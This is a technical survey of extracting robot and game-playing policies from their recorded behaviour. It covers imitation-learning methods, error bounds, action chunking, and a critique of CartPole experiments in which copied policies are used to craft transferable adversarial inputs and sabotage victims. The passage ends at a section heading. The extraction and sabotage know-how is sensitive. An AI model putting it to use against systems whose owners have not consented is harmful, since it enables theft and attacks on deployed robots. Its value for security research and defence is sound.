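# Copying robot and game-playing policies from their behaviour: attacks, evidence and protections

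## What it means to copy a robot's policy

A policy is the function that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. In a robot, it turns perception into motor commands; in a game-playing program, it picks the next move. Engineers obtain policies by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score), from human demonstrations, or by adapting large pretrained models, all of which cost money. But a policy is useful only when it acts, and anyone close enough can record what it does. Policy extraction means using this behaviour to build a copy of the policy, or to learn the goal behind it, without reading the policy's internal parameters. The policy under attack is called the victim policy. Researchers have attempted policy extraction since at least 2019, mostly in simulation and on small tasks.

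### An arm that reaches for a cup

Suppose a robot arm on a table has to reach for a cup. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the *state* of a system as the smallest set of variables that, together with future commands, determines how the system will evolve. For the arm, these are the angles and velocities of the joints and the position of the cup. An *action* is the command for one time step, such as a torque on each joint. A *trajectory* is the record of one attempt, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for each step. For the arm, it might be minus the distance from gripper to cup, minus a small penalty for torque. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

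A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An outsider sees only the torque that the robot's arm applied, not those probabilities.

A real robot's policy usually receives camera images and joint readings rather than the full state. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of the security of robots built on large pretrained models, describes a policy module that takes the observations so far and a high-level plan and outputs an action. A separate module then converts that action into feasible motor commands. A vision-language-action (VLA) model, which maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot actions, covers both planning and the policy. An attacker who records motor commands therefore has slightly different data from one who records the policy's own output, and a copy trained on motor commands may also have learned some of the low-level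 control.

### Three ways to learn from recorded behaviour

*Behavioural cloning* treats the problem as supervised learning. Given recorded pairs of state and action $(s_i, a_i)$ from the victim, the attacker adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a new policy to make its actions agree with the recorded ones:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

For torques the loss $\ell$ can be the squared difference. The copy needs no practice in the environment. Its known weakness is compounding error, in which small mistakes lead the copy into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger ones. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that cloning did excellently on Reacher, a simulated arm task close to the example here, and needed fewer demonstrations than the more elaborate method they proposed.

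*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function under which the observed behaviour is good. Ho and Ermon work with a version that looks for a cost; with the sign turned round, so that the unknown is a reward, it reads

$$\max_r \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_V}[r(s,a)] - \max_\pi \big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(s,a)] + H(\pi) \big) \Big\}$$

where $\pi_V$ is the victim policy, each expectation runs over the discounted sum along a trajectory, and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is. In words: find a reward on which the victim's recordings score well compared with the best that any policy could manage, with a bonus for randomness. The attacker then trains a policy on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. For the arm, the result might amount to "near the cup is good, jerking is bad", and that could carry over to an arm with different joints, where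 a clone of the torques would be useless. The catch is that many different rewards explain the same behaviour. Many IRL algorithms are also expensive, because they run reinforcement learning again in every round.

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced, goes for the policy directly. It pits the copy against a classifier $D$ that tries to tell the copy's behaviour from the victim's:

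$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_V}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the objective favours randomness. In each round, the copy first generates new trajectories by acting in the environment. The classifier then learns to give high values to the copy's pairs of state and action and low values to the victim's. Finally, the copy takes a reinforcement-learning step with $\log D$ as its cost, which pushes it towards pairs that the classifier gives low values. With the best possible classifier, the first two terms measure (up to a constant) the Jensen-Shannon divergence between how often the copy and the victim visit each pair of state and action. The copy therefore learns to reach the same states as the victim, as well as to act as the victim does in them.

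Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) does not give the attacker a reward function, so *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, does not fully count it as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The method is ten years old and still in use. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), on imitation among several agents, sets out the same objective. GAIL also requires practice in the environment. Ho and Ermon reported that it needed about as many samples from the environment as the original experts had needed to learn from the true reward.

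The methods for copying a policy were developed for legitimate uses. Gammelli and colleagues teach cloning and IRL as the two main approaches to imitation learning, and they describe the expert to imitate as typically "a human operator or a pre-existing control policy". An engineer who trains a small, fast network to reproduce a slow planner runs the same procedure as a thief. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) present a theorem that extraction can be cast as imitation learning, which follows largely from their definitions, since both tasks ask for actions close to the expert's. The difference between the engineer and the thief is whether the policy's owner agreed. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, object that others can clone the policies on deployed robots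 "without consent from the owners". Anyone trying to protect a policy therefore faces attackers who can use tools from mainstream robotics, and those tools improve for reasons unrelated to theft.

### What the attacker has to work with

Gong and colleagues grade attacks on robots by the attacker's level of access: none, black-box, gray-box or white-box. These grades are too coarse for copying, because nearly every case of policy extraction is black-box in the usual sense. The term covers both a person who films a robot with a phone and a person who can send its controller a million invented sensor readings, although their access is very different. Five kinds of access matter, and an attacker may have several at once.

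- Video or motion tracks only. The attacker films a robot in a public place, such as a delivery robot on a pavement or the arm at work behind a shop window. The film gives states, or the visible part of them, and no actions, so plain behavioural cloning has nothing to fit. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) offers a way round this: it matches the victim's transitions from one state to the next, $(s, s')$, where GAIL matches pairs of state and action.

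- Recorded states and actions. Someone who buys or rents the robot can run it and log what goes in and what comes out. Common software makes this easier than it sounds. In the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot software, components publish sensor readings and commands under named topics, and any number of other components can subscribe without the publisher's being aware of them. An intruder on the robot's internal network could in principle do the same, although the newer ROS 2 has better security.

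- A simulator of the task as well. GAIL needs somewhere for the copy to practise. For a game this is the game itself; for the arm it is a physics simulator with the right dimensions, or a second arm. The attacker whom Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, describe watches the victim without interfering and also has a replica of its environment.

- Query access. Here the attacker chooses the inputs and receives the victim's actions. This is the standard picture for other kinds of AI model: *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, defines model extraction as cloning a deployed model by querying it repeatedly and observing its outputs. The robotic counterpart is a networked controller, one that takes sensor readings over a connection and returns commands. Queries also help against compounding error, because the attacker can let the copy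 act, collect the states it stumbles into, and ask the victim what it would have done there.

- Knowledge of the reward. A game displays its score. The arm's purpose is obvious too, though the exact charge for torque is not. Behzadan and Hsu assume that their attacker observes the victim's reward perfectly at every step, which is plausible for a game and a good deal to ask of a robot somebody else trained.

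An attacker who has both the reward and a simulator could train a policy from scratch instead of copying one. Judging by Ho and Ermon's sample counts, copying with GAIL would take that attacker only a little less practice, though they expected that starting from behavioural cloning would shorten it considerably. Recordings of the victim are most useful to someone who cannot write down the reward, has no simulator, or wants this particular policy, including its habits.

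In the first two cases the attacker relies on *passive observation*, which means recording the victim as it acts without choosing its inputs. This is still true if the attacker has a simulator or knows the reward. The border with query access is blurry in practice. The buyer of the arm can put the cup anywhere on the table, which sets the starting state, but the arm's actions determine all the later ones. Chen and colleagues also blur the border. Their threat model says that the attacker operates the victim in its normal environment "without manipulating the states", but in the proof of their theorem the attacker picks states at random and feeds them to the victim. An attacker who can do this is considerably stronger, and on most physical robots would have to bypass the sensors.

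Reading a policy's parameters out of the device is different from copying its behaviour. Behaviour alone can never reveal the exact weights of a typical neural network, because different weights can produce the same outputs. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, a study of classifiers, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain that the outputs don't change if one reorders the neurons in a layer, or multiplies a neuron's input by a positive number and divides its output by the same number. An observer can at most obtain a network that behaves identically. Someone with physical access to the hardware can also use side channels, which are leaks such as power draw. Jagielski and colleagues cite an attack that reconstructed a network from the power consumption of its microprocessor, and *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*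 (2021) finds that most published side-channel work on networks in embedded devices aims at extraction. The remedies for these attacks are shielded chips and encrypted storage, which don't stop someone from filming the robot and copying its behaviour.

### How good a copy, and what for

Suppose a robot arm reaches a cup nine times in ten, always swings wide to the left, and fumbles when the cup is black. One copy has the same success rate but takes a straight path. Another swings wide to the left and fumbles black cups, like the original.

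A copy is a *performance match* if it earns about as much reward as the victim policy, and a *behavioural match* if it chooses the same actions, including the mistakes. The extraction literature calls these goals accuracy and fidelity, respectively. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the two conflict whenever the victim is imperfect, because a copy cannot both repeat the victim's errors and correct them.

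The simplest measure of performance match is the return ratio, which is the copy's average total reward divided by the victim's. The ratio is misleading when rewards are negative, as they are for the arm. If the victim averages −1 and the copy averages −2, the ratio is 2 even though the copy performs worse. Ho and Ermon avoid this problem by using a scale on which a policy that acts at random scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

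Measuring how closely a copy's behaviour matches the victim's requires choosing which states to test on. For classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues define the match as the probability that copy and victim give the same label to an input drawn from a stated distribution. A policy could be tested on the states the victim visits or on those the copy visits, and agreement on the first set does not guarantee agreement on the second. With continuous torques, exact agreement almost never happens, so the measure has to be a distance instead. Chen and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two policies' actions.

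Their formal definition of a successful extraction requires both kinds of match, with the gap in expected reward below one threshold and the distance between actions below another. But as written, the definition measures both gaps on the same fixed sequence of states. A fair test of performance has to let the copy act on its own, because it then generates its own sequence, and a small error in the first second may put the gripper somewhere the victim never went.

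The standard a copy must meet depends on the attacker's motive, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two. The first is theft for economic gain. A rival arm-maker wants an arm that reaches cups, does not care about the leftward swing, and would prefer a copy without the fumble, so a performance match is enough. The second is reconnaissance, where the attacker uses the copy to prepare a further attack. With the copy's parameters, the attacker can search offline for a disturbance that makes it fail, such as a sticker on the cup, and then try the same disturbance on the victim, without having sent it any suspicious inputs during the search. For this attacker, the fumble is the valuable part of the copy. Jagielski and colleagues argue that such attacks transfer better the more closely the copy matches the victim's behaviour.

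A copy may not have to match the original policy very closely to be useful in an attack. In a simulated pole-balancing task, Behzadan and Hsu stopped training their copies well before the copies had learned to do the task optimally, and still used them to train effective attacks on the original policies.

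## How much observation a copy needs

A copy can agree with the victim policy in 999 of every 1,000 recorded states and still fail when it acts on its own. How badly it can fail depends on what the attacker has besides the recordings. Imitation learning theory covers this question, with the victim as the expert and the copy as the learner. Most of its results are worst-case bounds, which describe the least favourable task that fits the assumptions, so a particular robot may be far easier to copy than the bounds imply.

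### How small mistakes compound

For the arm that reaches for a cup, behavioural cloning fits the copy to states on the victim's own path. At some point the copy applies slightly too much torque, and the gripper ends up two centimetres to the right of anywhere the victim went. The victim might have corrected the error at once, but the recordings don't show what it would do from that position, so the copy's next command is little better than a guess. A bad command moves the gripper further from the recorded path, where the next command is likely to be worse.

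Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that the copy picks a different action from the victim's, averaged over the states the victim visits. Let $T$ be the number of steps in an attempt, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the copy's expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{victim}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound contains $T^2$ because the chance of going wrong at least once over $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$, and a single mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the bound and points out that it is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra cost grows with $T^2$.

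With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, the bound allows an extra cost of 40, out of a possible 200. The Cliff task in *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows how such a small error rate can do this much damage. In Cliff, one wrong action leaves the agent stuck at the bottom for good. Suppose a copy errs only at the first step, in one attempt out of five. Its error rate averaged over the 200 steps is 0.2/200, or 0.001. But each failed attempt has a cost of about 200, so the average cost per attempt is about 40.

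At $T = 1{,}000$, the same error rate gives a bound of 1,000, the maximum possible loss for any policy, so the bound is uninformative. A controller that issues 50 commands a second reaches 1,000 steps in 20 seconds.

### What queries and a simulator add

Ross and Bagnell's bound applies to an attacker who has recordings and nothing else. With query access, the attacker can fill the gap in the data by asking the victim about the states a copy reaches. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, does this in rounds, starting from an ordinary clone. After each round the attacker adds the victim's answers to the data and trains a new copy on everything collected so far, which then acts in the next round. In tests on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods. Its guarantee is

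$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{victim}) + uT\varepsilon + O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error on the states gathered over all the rounds, most of which the copies reached themselves. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the victim takes over immediately afterwards. If the victim recovers quickly, $u$ is near 1, and the figures above give an extra cost of about 0.2, plus a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. In Cliff, where nobody can recover, $u$ is about 200 and the bound is 40 again. Queries are valuable where the victim can recover and the recordings don't show how.

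An attacker may also need many answers from the victim. The finite-data version of the guarantee requires on the order of $T^2$ rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 40,000 rounds of 200 answers each for $T = 200$, or eight million answers. Ross and colleagues expected a finer analysis to reduce the rounds to order $T$, which would mean about 40,000 answers. Experiments would have to show how many an attacker needs in practice. Someone who has bought the robot could collect them without inventing any sensor readings. They could let the copy drive the motors while the victim receives the same readings, and log the victim's commands without sending them to the motors.

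Swamy and colleagues analyse simulator access in the same framework as recordings and queries. The table leaves out constants and again uses $u$ for how hard it is to recover from a mistake.

| The attacker has | Worst-case extra cost | What $\varepsilon$ compares |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | $\varepsilon T^2$ | Copy's and victim's actions, in the victim's states |
| Recordings and a simulator | $\varepsilon T$ | Copy's whole behaviour, including the states it reaches, with the victim's |
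| A simulator and queries | $u\varepsilon T$ | Copy's and victim's actions, in the copy's states |

Swamy and colleagues also give tasks on which a copy trained only on recordings does lose $\varepsilon T^2$, so the gap between the rows isn't specific to one algorithm. GAIL, which uses a classifier, belongs in or near the row with the simulator.

Putting 0.001 into all three rows gives a misleading comparison, because the three errors are not equally hard to make small. The copy that falls off the cliff one time in five has an error rate of 0.001 in the victim's states. But a classifier applied to the copy's own runs detects it at the bottom in a fifth of all steps, so by that measure its error is about 0.2, and $0.2 \times 200$ is again 40. The simulator exposes this fault without correcting it, and the attacker can then keep training until the fault is gone, without the victim's help. This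 makes a good simulator at least as useful as queries in the worst case.

### Button presses and torques

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. An attacker would rather know how many recordings are needed to reduce the error, and two more recent analyses reach opposite conclusions about that.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, in which the copy pays $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the action the victim actually took. This is already the usual loss for choices among discrete options. If the victim is deterministic and the attacker records $n$ attempts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

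$$\text{lost reward} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the attacker's model can represent. The number of steps does not appear. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 recorded attempts guarantee a copy that loses at most a tenth of $R$, whether an attempt lasts 200 steps or 2,000. (A neural network isn't a list of a million policies, of course. For a simple family of policies with $d$ adjustable weights, the loss scales roughly as $Rd/n$, so a bigger model needs more recordings.)

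The argument treats a whole attempt as one unit. Until the copy and the victim first disagree, they pass through the same states, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever one chooses the actions. This doesn't contradict the $T^2$ bound, since a copy that falls off the cliff one time in five still loses 40. But the attacker's 1,400 recordings include 1,400 examples of the first step, and a copy that gets that step wrong so often would fit them badly.

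The guarantee assumes that the attacker's model can represent the victim policy exactly, that the total reward has a limit, and that the copy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural-network policies do. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that queries cannot improve the result in general, even if the victim recovers easily from mistakes and the attacker knows the dynamics. They say queries may still help when the model can't represent the victim exactly, which must be common in theft because the attacker has to guess the victim's design. In their experiments on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beam Rider, longer attempts did not make the copies worse.

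Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such results may not carry over to motors, because both Ross and Bagnell's bound and that of Foster and colleagues depend on how often the copy and victim choose exactly the same action. This works for a joystick with four positions. But when a torque can take any value, a copy trained on $n$ examples may get within $1/n$ of the right number and still practically never match it. Its rate of exact disagreement is then 1, and the bounds guarantee nothing. An attacker could round torques to a grid, but the rounding errors can also compound.

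How fast the copy's errors compound depends on how it corrects deviations, and the recordings don't fully show how to do this. A good victim stays so close to its path that the data contain no deviations in some directions, so the attacker cannot tell which way to push back. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a single number that should stay at zero. At each step the system multiplies the number by either $+\rho$ or $-\rho$ and then adds the action. The attacker knows $\rho$ but not the sign. If $\rho$ is 1.05 and the copy answers a deviation $x$ with the action $kx$, each step multiplies the deviation's size by $|1.05 + k|$ or $|-1.05 + k|$, depending on the sign. With $k = 0$ the factor is 1.05 for both signs, and with $k = -0.5$ it is 0.55 for the positive sign and 1.55 for the negative. No $k$ brings both factors below 1.05, and over 200 steps a factor of 1.05 magnifies an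 error about 17,000 times.

Their main theorem is more surprising, because it holds even for systems in which disturbances die out by themselves. It covers every method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy that depends on the current state, with at most some noise of a fixed kind added. On some such systems, the copy's error when it acts for $T$ steps is at least proportional to $1.05^T$ times its error on the victim's states, up to a ceiling. The theorem also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, unless the attacker has a simulator, and to attackers who know the reward. If disturbances can grow by themselves, as they do in a machine that falls over without control, the factor becomes $2^T$ and applies to every method that learns only from recordings. At that rate, an error of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten steps.

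These systems were built to be hard to copy. The $2^T$ theorem as stated covers 200 steps only if the state has at least 48 numbers, whereas the joint angles and velocities of a seven-jointed arm make up only 14. The simulated walker that Foster and colleagues copied also has continuous torques, but its copies did not get worse with time. Still, Simchowitz and colleagues' assumptions are closer to a physical robot than Foster and colleagues' are, because a robot's commands are usually continuous and an outsider seldom knows the friction and loads exactly. The guarantee that doesn't depend on $T$ fits games with a fixed set of buttons much better than it fits robots.

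When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard systems, the cloned policy performed worse when run as training went on, even as it matched held-out recordings more closely. An attacker who can only check a copy against recordings would therefore not notice the decline. Random commands did better on this system than every policy trained on the data.

### Chunks of actions and noisy demonstrations

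Simchowitz and colleagues list several ways around their main theorem. An attacker who knows the dynamics can restrict the search to copies that keep the system stable, though this may take a great deal of computation. Plain cloning is enough if the recordings happen to cover the states near the victim's path thoroughly. The copy can also be a more complicated kind of policy than the theorem assumes, such as one that uses *action chunking*, which is common in robotics. Such a policy predicts several actions at once and carries out some or all of them before observing the state again.

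Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking removes the exponential growth in error if disturbances die out by themselves. The copy doesn't react to its own errors while a chunk runs, so it can't worsen them with a wrong correction, and the system's natural stability shrinks them. The copy's error when it acts is then at most a constant times its error on the recordings, however long the task lasts. Fairly short chunks suffice, but the copy has to execute them, so predicting eight actions and using only the first gives no protection. In a simulated task of hanging up a tool, with 100 recorded attempts, they found that executing slightly longer chunks drastically raised the success rate.

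A passive observer could use this remedy, because it needs only ordinary recordings of states and actions and changes only how the attacker trains and runs the copy. Many robot arms may also meet the condition about disturbances. These arms receive target positions for the gripper, and a fast low-level controller moves the gripper to them. Zhang and colleagues argue that such an arm is stable in the required sense when position commands are treated as its input. The same arm might not be stable in this sense under direct torque commands.

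Two papers from the second half of 2026 complicate this explanation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, 2026) trained policies on 50 human demonstrations of each of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, and also ran tests on real robots. On the simulated tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from an old observation did at least as well as chunking. This is partly because people react late, so the demonstrators' actions were easiest to predict from what they had seen ten steps earlier. Elsewhere, Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking also helps because the policy learns to predict each action from several different delays, and so behaves like an average over several models.

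A victim policy has no human reaction time, so an attacker should expect less from the part of the effect that reaction time causes. But Lazzati and colleagues note that nearly every large robot policy now executes actions in chunks. Such a victim's action depends on what it observed when the current chunk began, so an attacker who pairs each action with the latest observation would fit the wrong relationship.

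In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested the stability condition in Zhang and colleagues' theorem by injecting a small error into an action and measuring whether it grew or shrank, both while the rest of the chunk ran and when the policy replanned. The error did not reliably shrink in either case, and when it grew during a chunk, replanning seldom reversed the growth. This is a single author's work, but it suggests that an attacker cannot assume this stability. Goyal recommends training policies on deviations they must recover from, and a passive observer will find few of those in the recordings.

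For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues propose causing deviations on purpose. They add random noise to the commands sent to the motors during some demonstrations, but record the commands the expert intended. The data then show how the expert recovers in the directions in which errors would otherwise grow. In a simulated running task, this did about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly, such as DAgger. Some demonstrations must be left undisturbed, because noise in all of them would bias the copy. While a passer-by filming the robot has to wait for someone to bump into it, a buyer can create disturbances by shaking the table or adding noise between the controller and the motors, without sending the victim a false sensor reading.

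### What a protection would have to take away

For a game with a fixed set of actions, theory predicts that recordings are enough to copy a program's policy, and that the number of recordings determines how good the copy is. Limiting queries would give little protection, because queries add nothing to recordings in general when the attacker's model is rich enough. The owner would have to limit how many complete games outsiders can record, which is hard if the program plays in public.

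An arm under position control is in much the same situation, provided its disturbances die out, because chunking means the attacker needs only recordings. The owner can still try to hide the commands. Every bound above that relies on recordings alone assumes that the attacker has the commands as well as the states, and film shows only the states.

Machines that fall or drift without constant correction, such as legged robots and drones, should be the hardest to copy by watching. The attacker needs queries, a simulator or disturbed demonstrations, so refusing queries and blocking access to the wiring could make copying meaningfully harder. It is more difficult to stop an attacker from building a simulator, because the laws of mechanics are public and a competitor can buy the same motors or the whole machine.

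Random behaviour is a doubtful protection in theory. Foster and colleagues show that the reward lost in copying a deterministic victim shrinks as $1/n$, where $n is the number of recordings, but can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if the victim is randomised. To cut the loss to a tenth, the attacker then needs a hundred times as many recordings instead of ten times as many. But the size of the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term depends on how much the victim's random choices differ in value. If the arm picks at random between two equally good paths to the cup, that term is zero, and an attacker who only wants to match its performance is hardly delayed. The delay comes from choices that make some attempts worse than others, and these also reduce the victim's own performance in everyday use.

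On a physical robot, noise could help the attacker, because it pushes the robot off its usual path and the recordings then include recoveries they would otherwise lack. If the attacker can log the commands before the noise is added, the owner has carried out most of Zhang and colleagues' procedure for them. If the victim always has noise, the copy will have some error, but the minimum error that Zhang and colleagues prove shrinks with the fourth power of the noise, so that minimum is close to zero when the noise is small.

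An attacker who wants to match a policy's behaviour, including its mistakes, has a harder task than most of these bounds describe. Recordings can't reveal that a robot fumbles black cups unless someone put a black cup on the table. To find faults in rare situations, the attacker has to create those situations or query the victim, so limiting queries still helps against this kind of attacker even when recordings are plentiful.

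## Simulated agents copied from recorded play: CartPole and Pong

In theory, recordings of play alone are enough to copy a policy for a game with only a few buttons, and researchers began with such games. In 2019 Behzadan and Hsu attacked policies for CartPole, a balancing task. In 2020 Chen and colleagues attacked policies for CartPole and the Atari game Pong, in a paper whose final version appeared in 2021. They called theirs the first extraction attack on deep reinforcement learning, although Behzadan and Hsu had described one a year earlier. All the experiments in both papers ran in simulation.

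In both papers, the attacker also has access to the game and its score, which are enough to train a policy from scratch, so the relevant measure is how much the recordings added beyond that.

In CartPole, a cart on a track carries a hinged pole. The policy receives four numbers (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and the speed of its tip) and pushes the cart left or right. It earns one point per step until the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves too far, or time runs out (after 500 steps in Behzadan and Hsu's version).

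### Learning from ten games

Behzadan and Hsu attacked three victim policies. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. The other two came from A2C and PPO2, which train a policy directly and use value estimates only to evaluate its actions. The attacker had a perfect view of the victim's reward, a replica of its environment, and a way to alter what the victim observed. The sets of recordings ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 steps, or two to ten full games if the victim never drops the pole.

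To make the copy, they used Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD). Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had devised this method to let a learner start from records of an earlier controller. The copy is a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well from then on. Training reduces a sum of four losses, in which $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ are adjustable weights:

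$$J = J_1 + \alpha J_n + \beta J_E + \eta J_W$$

- $J_1$ makes the estimates consistent from one step to the next. It is the squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and $r + \gamma Q'(s',a')$. Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that the current network rates highest there, and $Q'$ is an older version of the network. Using two versions reduces a tendency to overestimate.
- $J_n$ does the same over several steps, ten in this case. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) writes it as the squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and the rewards of the next $n$ steps plus the discounted value of the state that follows. A fall then affects the estimates for earlier states sooner.
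- $J_E$ is the imitation term, which penalises the copy unless it rates the victim's action clearly above the alternatives.
- $J_W$ penalises large network weights, to keep the copy from merely memorising a small set of recordings.

The imitation term is

$$J_E = \max_a \big[ Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a) \big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

where $a_E$ is the action the victim took. The margin $l$ is zero for that action and positive for any other; Behzadan and Hsu set it to 0.8. Suppose the victim pushed left, and the copy values left at 20.0 and right at 19.5. The loss is then $20.3 - 20.0 = 0.3$. With left still at 20.0, it disappears once the value of right falls to 19.2. Hester and colleagues found this term critical. The recordings contain only the actions that the victim took, so without the imitation term the network could give untried actions absurdly high values and spread them to other states.

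After 5,000 updates on the recordings alone, the copy starts to play in the replica. It then learns from both its own games and the recordings, which it never discards, but the imitation term applies only to the recordings. The copy can therefore become better than its teacher. In 14 of the 42 Atari games that Hester and colleagues tested, DQfD outscored the best human demonstration. DQfD is a strange choice for matching a victim's behaviour, because most of its training objective rewards good play whether or not the victim plays that way.

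Behzadan and Hsu show the first 100,000 steps of this practice and acknowledge that the copies had not reached optimal play by the end. Their companion paper on the same victims, *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019), reports that the DQN was trained for 100,000 steps, A2C for 500,000 and PPO2 for a million. The attacker thus used as many steps to train a mediocre copy of the DQN as its owner had used to train the original, and a tenth as many for PPO2.

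### Two attacks with mediocre copies

Behzadan and Hsu used the copies to try two kinds of sabotage. In the first, an adversary network trained by reinforcement learning chooses at each step whether to interfere. When it does, the victim takes the action to which the copy assigns the lowest value. The adversary loses one point for each interference and, at the end of the game, gains the difference between the maximum score and the victim's score. The experiment assumes that every interference succeeds.

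The other attack uses adversarial inputs, which are observations with a small change that makes a network choose differently. The attacker computes them on the copy with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$s_{\text{adv}} = s + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s L(s,a)\big)$$

This moves every number in the observation by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction most increases the copy's loss $L$ for the action it would have taken. Behzadan and Hsu set $\epsilon$ to 0.01, which is about half a degree for the pole's angle. When the altered observation changed the copy's action, they gave it to the victim and counted a successful transfer if the victim's action changed too.

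The table gives both results. Regret is the number of points the victim lost to the interference. The rows marked "none" come from the companion paper, where the adversary used the victim's own values instead of a copy's.

| Victim | Recorded steps used for the copy | Regret | Interferences per game | Transfers per 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | none (true values) | 491.15 | 6.95 | – |
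| DQN | 5,000 | 490.73 | 7.12 | 175.11 |
| DQN | 2,500 | 488.12 | 8.09 | 78.19 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 486.37 | 10.55 | 3.30 |
| A2C | none (true values) | 488.16 | 8.71 | – |
| A2C | 5,000 | 490.88 | 8.48 | 156.44 |
| A2C | 2,500 | 487.64 | 8.73 | 151.47 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 487.21 | 6.23 | 21.58 |
| PPO2 | none (true values) | 490.47 | 7.72 | – |
| PPO2 | 5,000 | 490.23 | 8.73 | 173.94 |
| PPO2 | 2,500 | 487.23 | 7.76 | 112.96 |
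| PPO2 | 1,000 | 477.61 | 7.31 | 74.71 |

The regret column looks alarming at first because an attacker needed only two recorded games and a copy that plays badly to make the victim lose nearly all of its 500 points.

But the regret figures are almost no use for judging the copies. The largest regret in the companion paper was 492, so every attack came close to the ceiling, and the attack using the A2C copy even did slightly better than the one using the victim's true values. CartPole has two actions, and this attacker can force either of them. Going by the masses and force in the standard simulator, a cart that gets the same push at every step drops its pole after about nine steps. The attacker could therefore cause a regret of about 491 without a copy or any recordings.

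The attacker may also have seen much more of the target policy than the recordings contain. In Behzadan and Hsu's description, the attacker practises against the target policy itself before the test, and in the companion paper it can train for up to 100,000 steps. If they ran the experiment that way, the 1,000 recorded steps were a small part of the attacker's access.

The transfer test is more informative because the attacker has to fool the victim rather than overrule it. For the DQN, the count fell from 175 to about 3 as the amount of recorded play shrank, which suggests that the recordings contributed to the attack. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the trend to the shrinking gap between the victim's training data and the copy's. A simpler explanation would be that copies trained on more recordings played better, and that any good player would have worked for the attack.

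Behzadan and Hsu's experiments can't separate these explanations, because they include no baseline without a copy, such as random noise of the same size or a policy trained in the replica without seeing the victim. Noise might well have worked too, because a policy that balances a pole spends much of its time near the point where it switches between left and right, and almost any nudge there can change its choice. A separately trained policy might also have worked, since Behzadan and Hsu cite a 2017 finding by Behzadan and Munir that adversarial inputs made for one policy can transfer to another from the same environment.

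The counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how many altered observations fooled the copy in the first place. The 3.30 could mean that the victim resisted nearly all of them or that the attacker found hardly any. Policies trained with A2C and PPO2 normally choose actions at random according to their probabilities, so unless Behzadan and Hsu switched this off, some of the changed actions would have changed without the attack. A changed action also doesn't necessarily make the pole fall. If the episodes ran for 500 steps, as the label on the results implies, the pole stayed up throughout, so either the changed actions were never carried out or they did little harm.

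### Identifying the training algorithm

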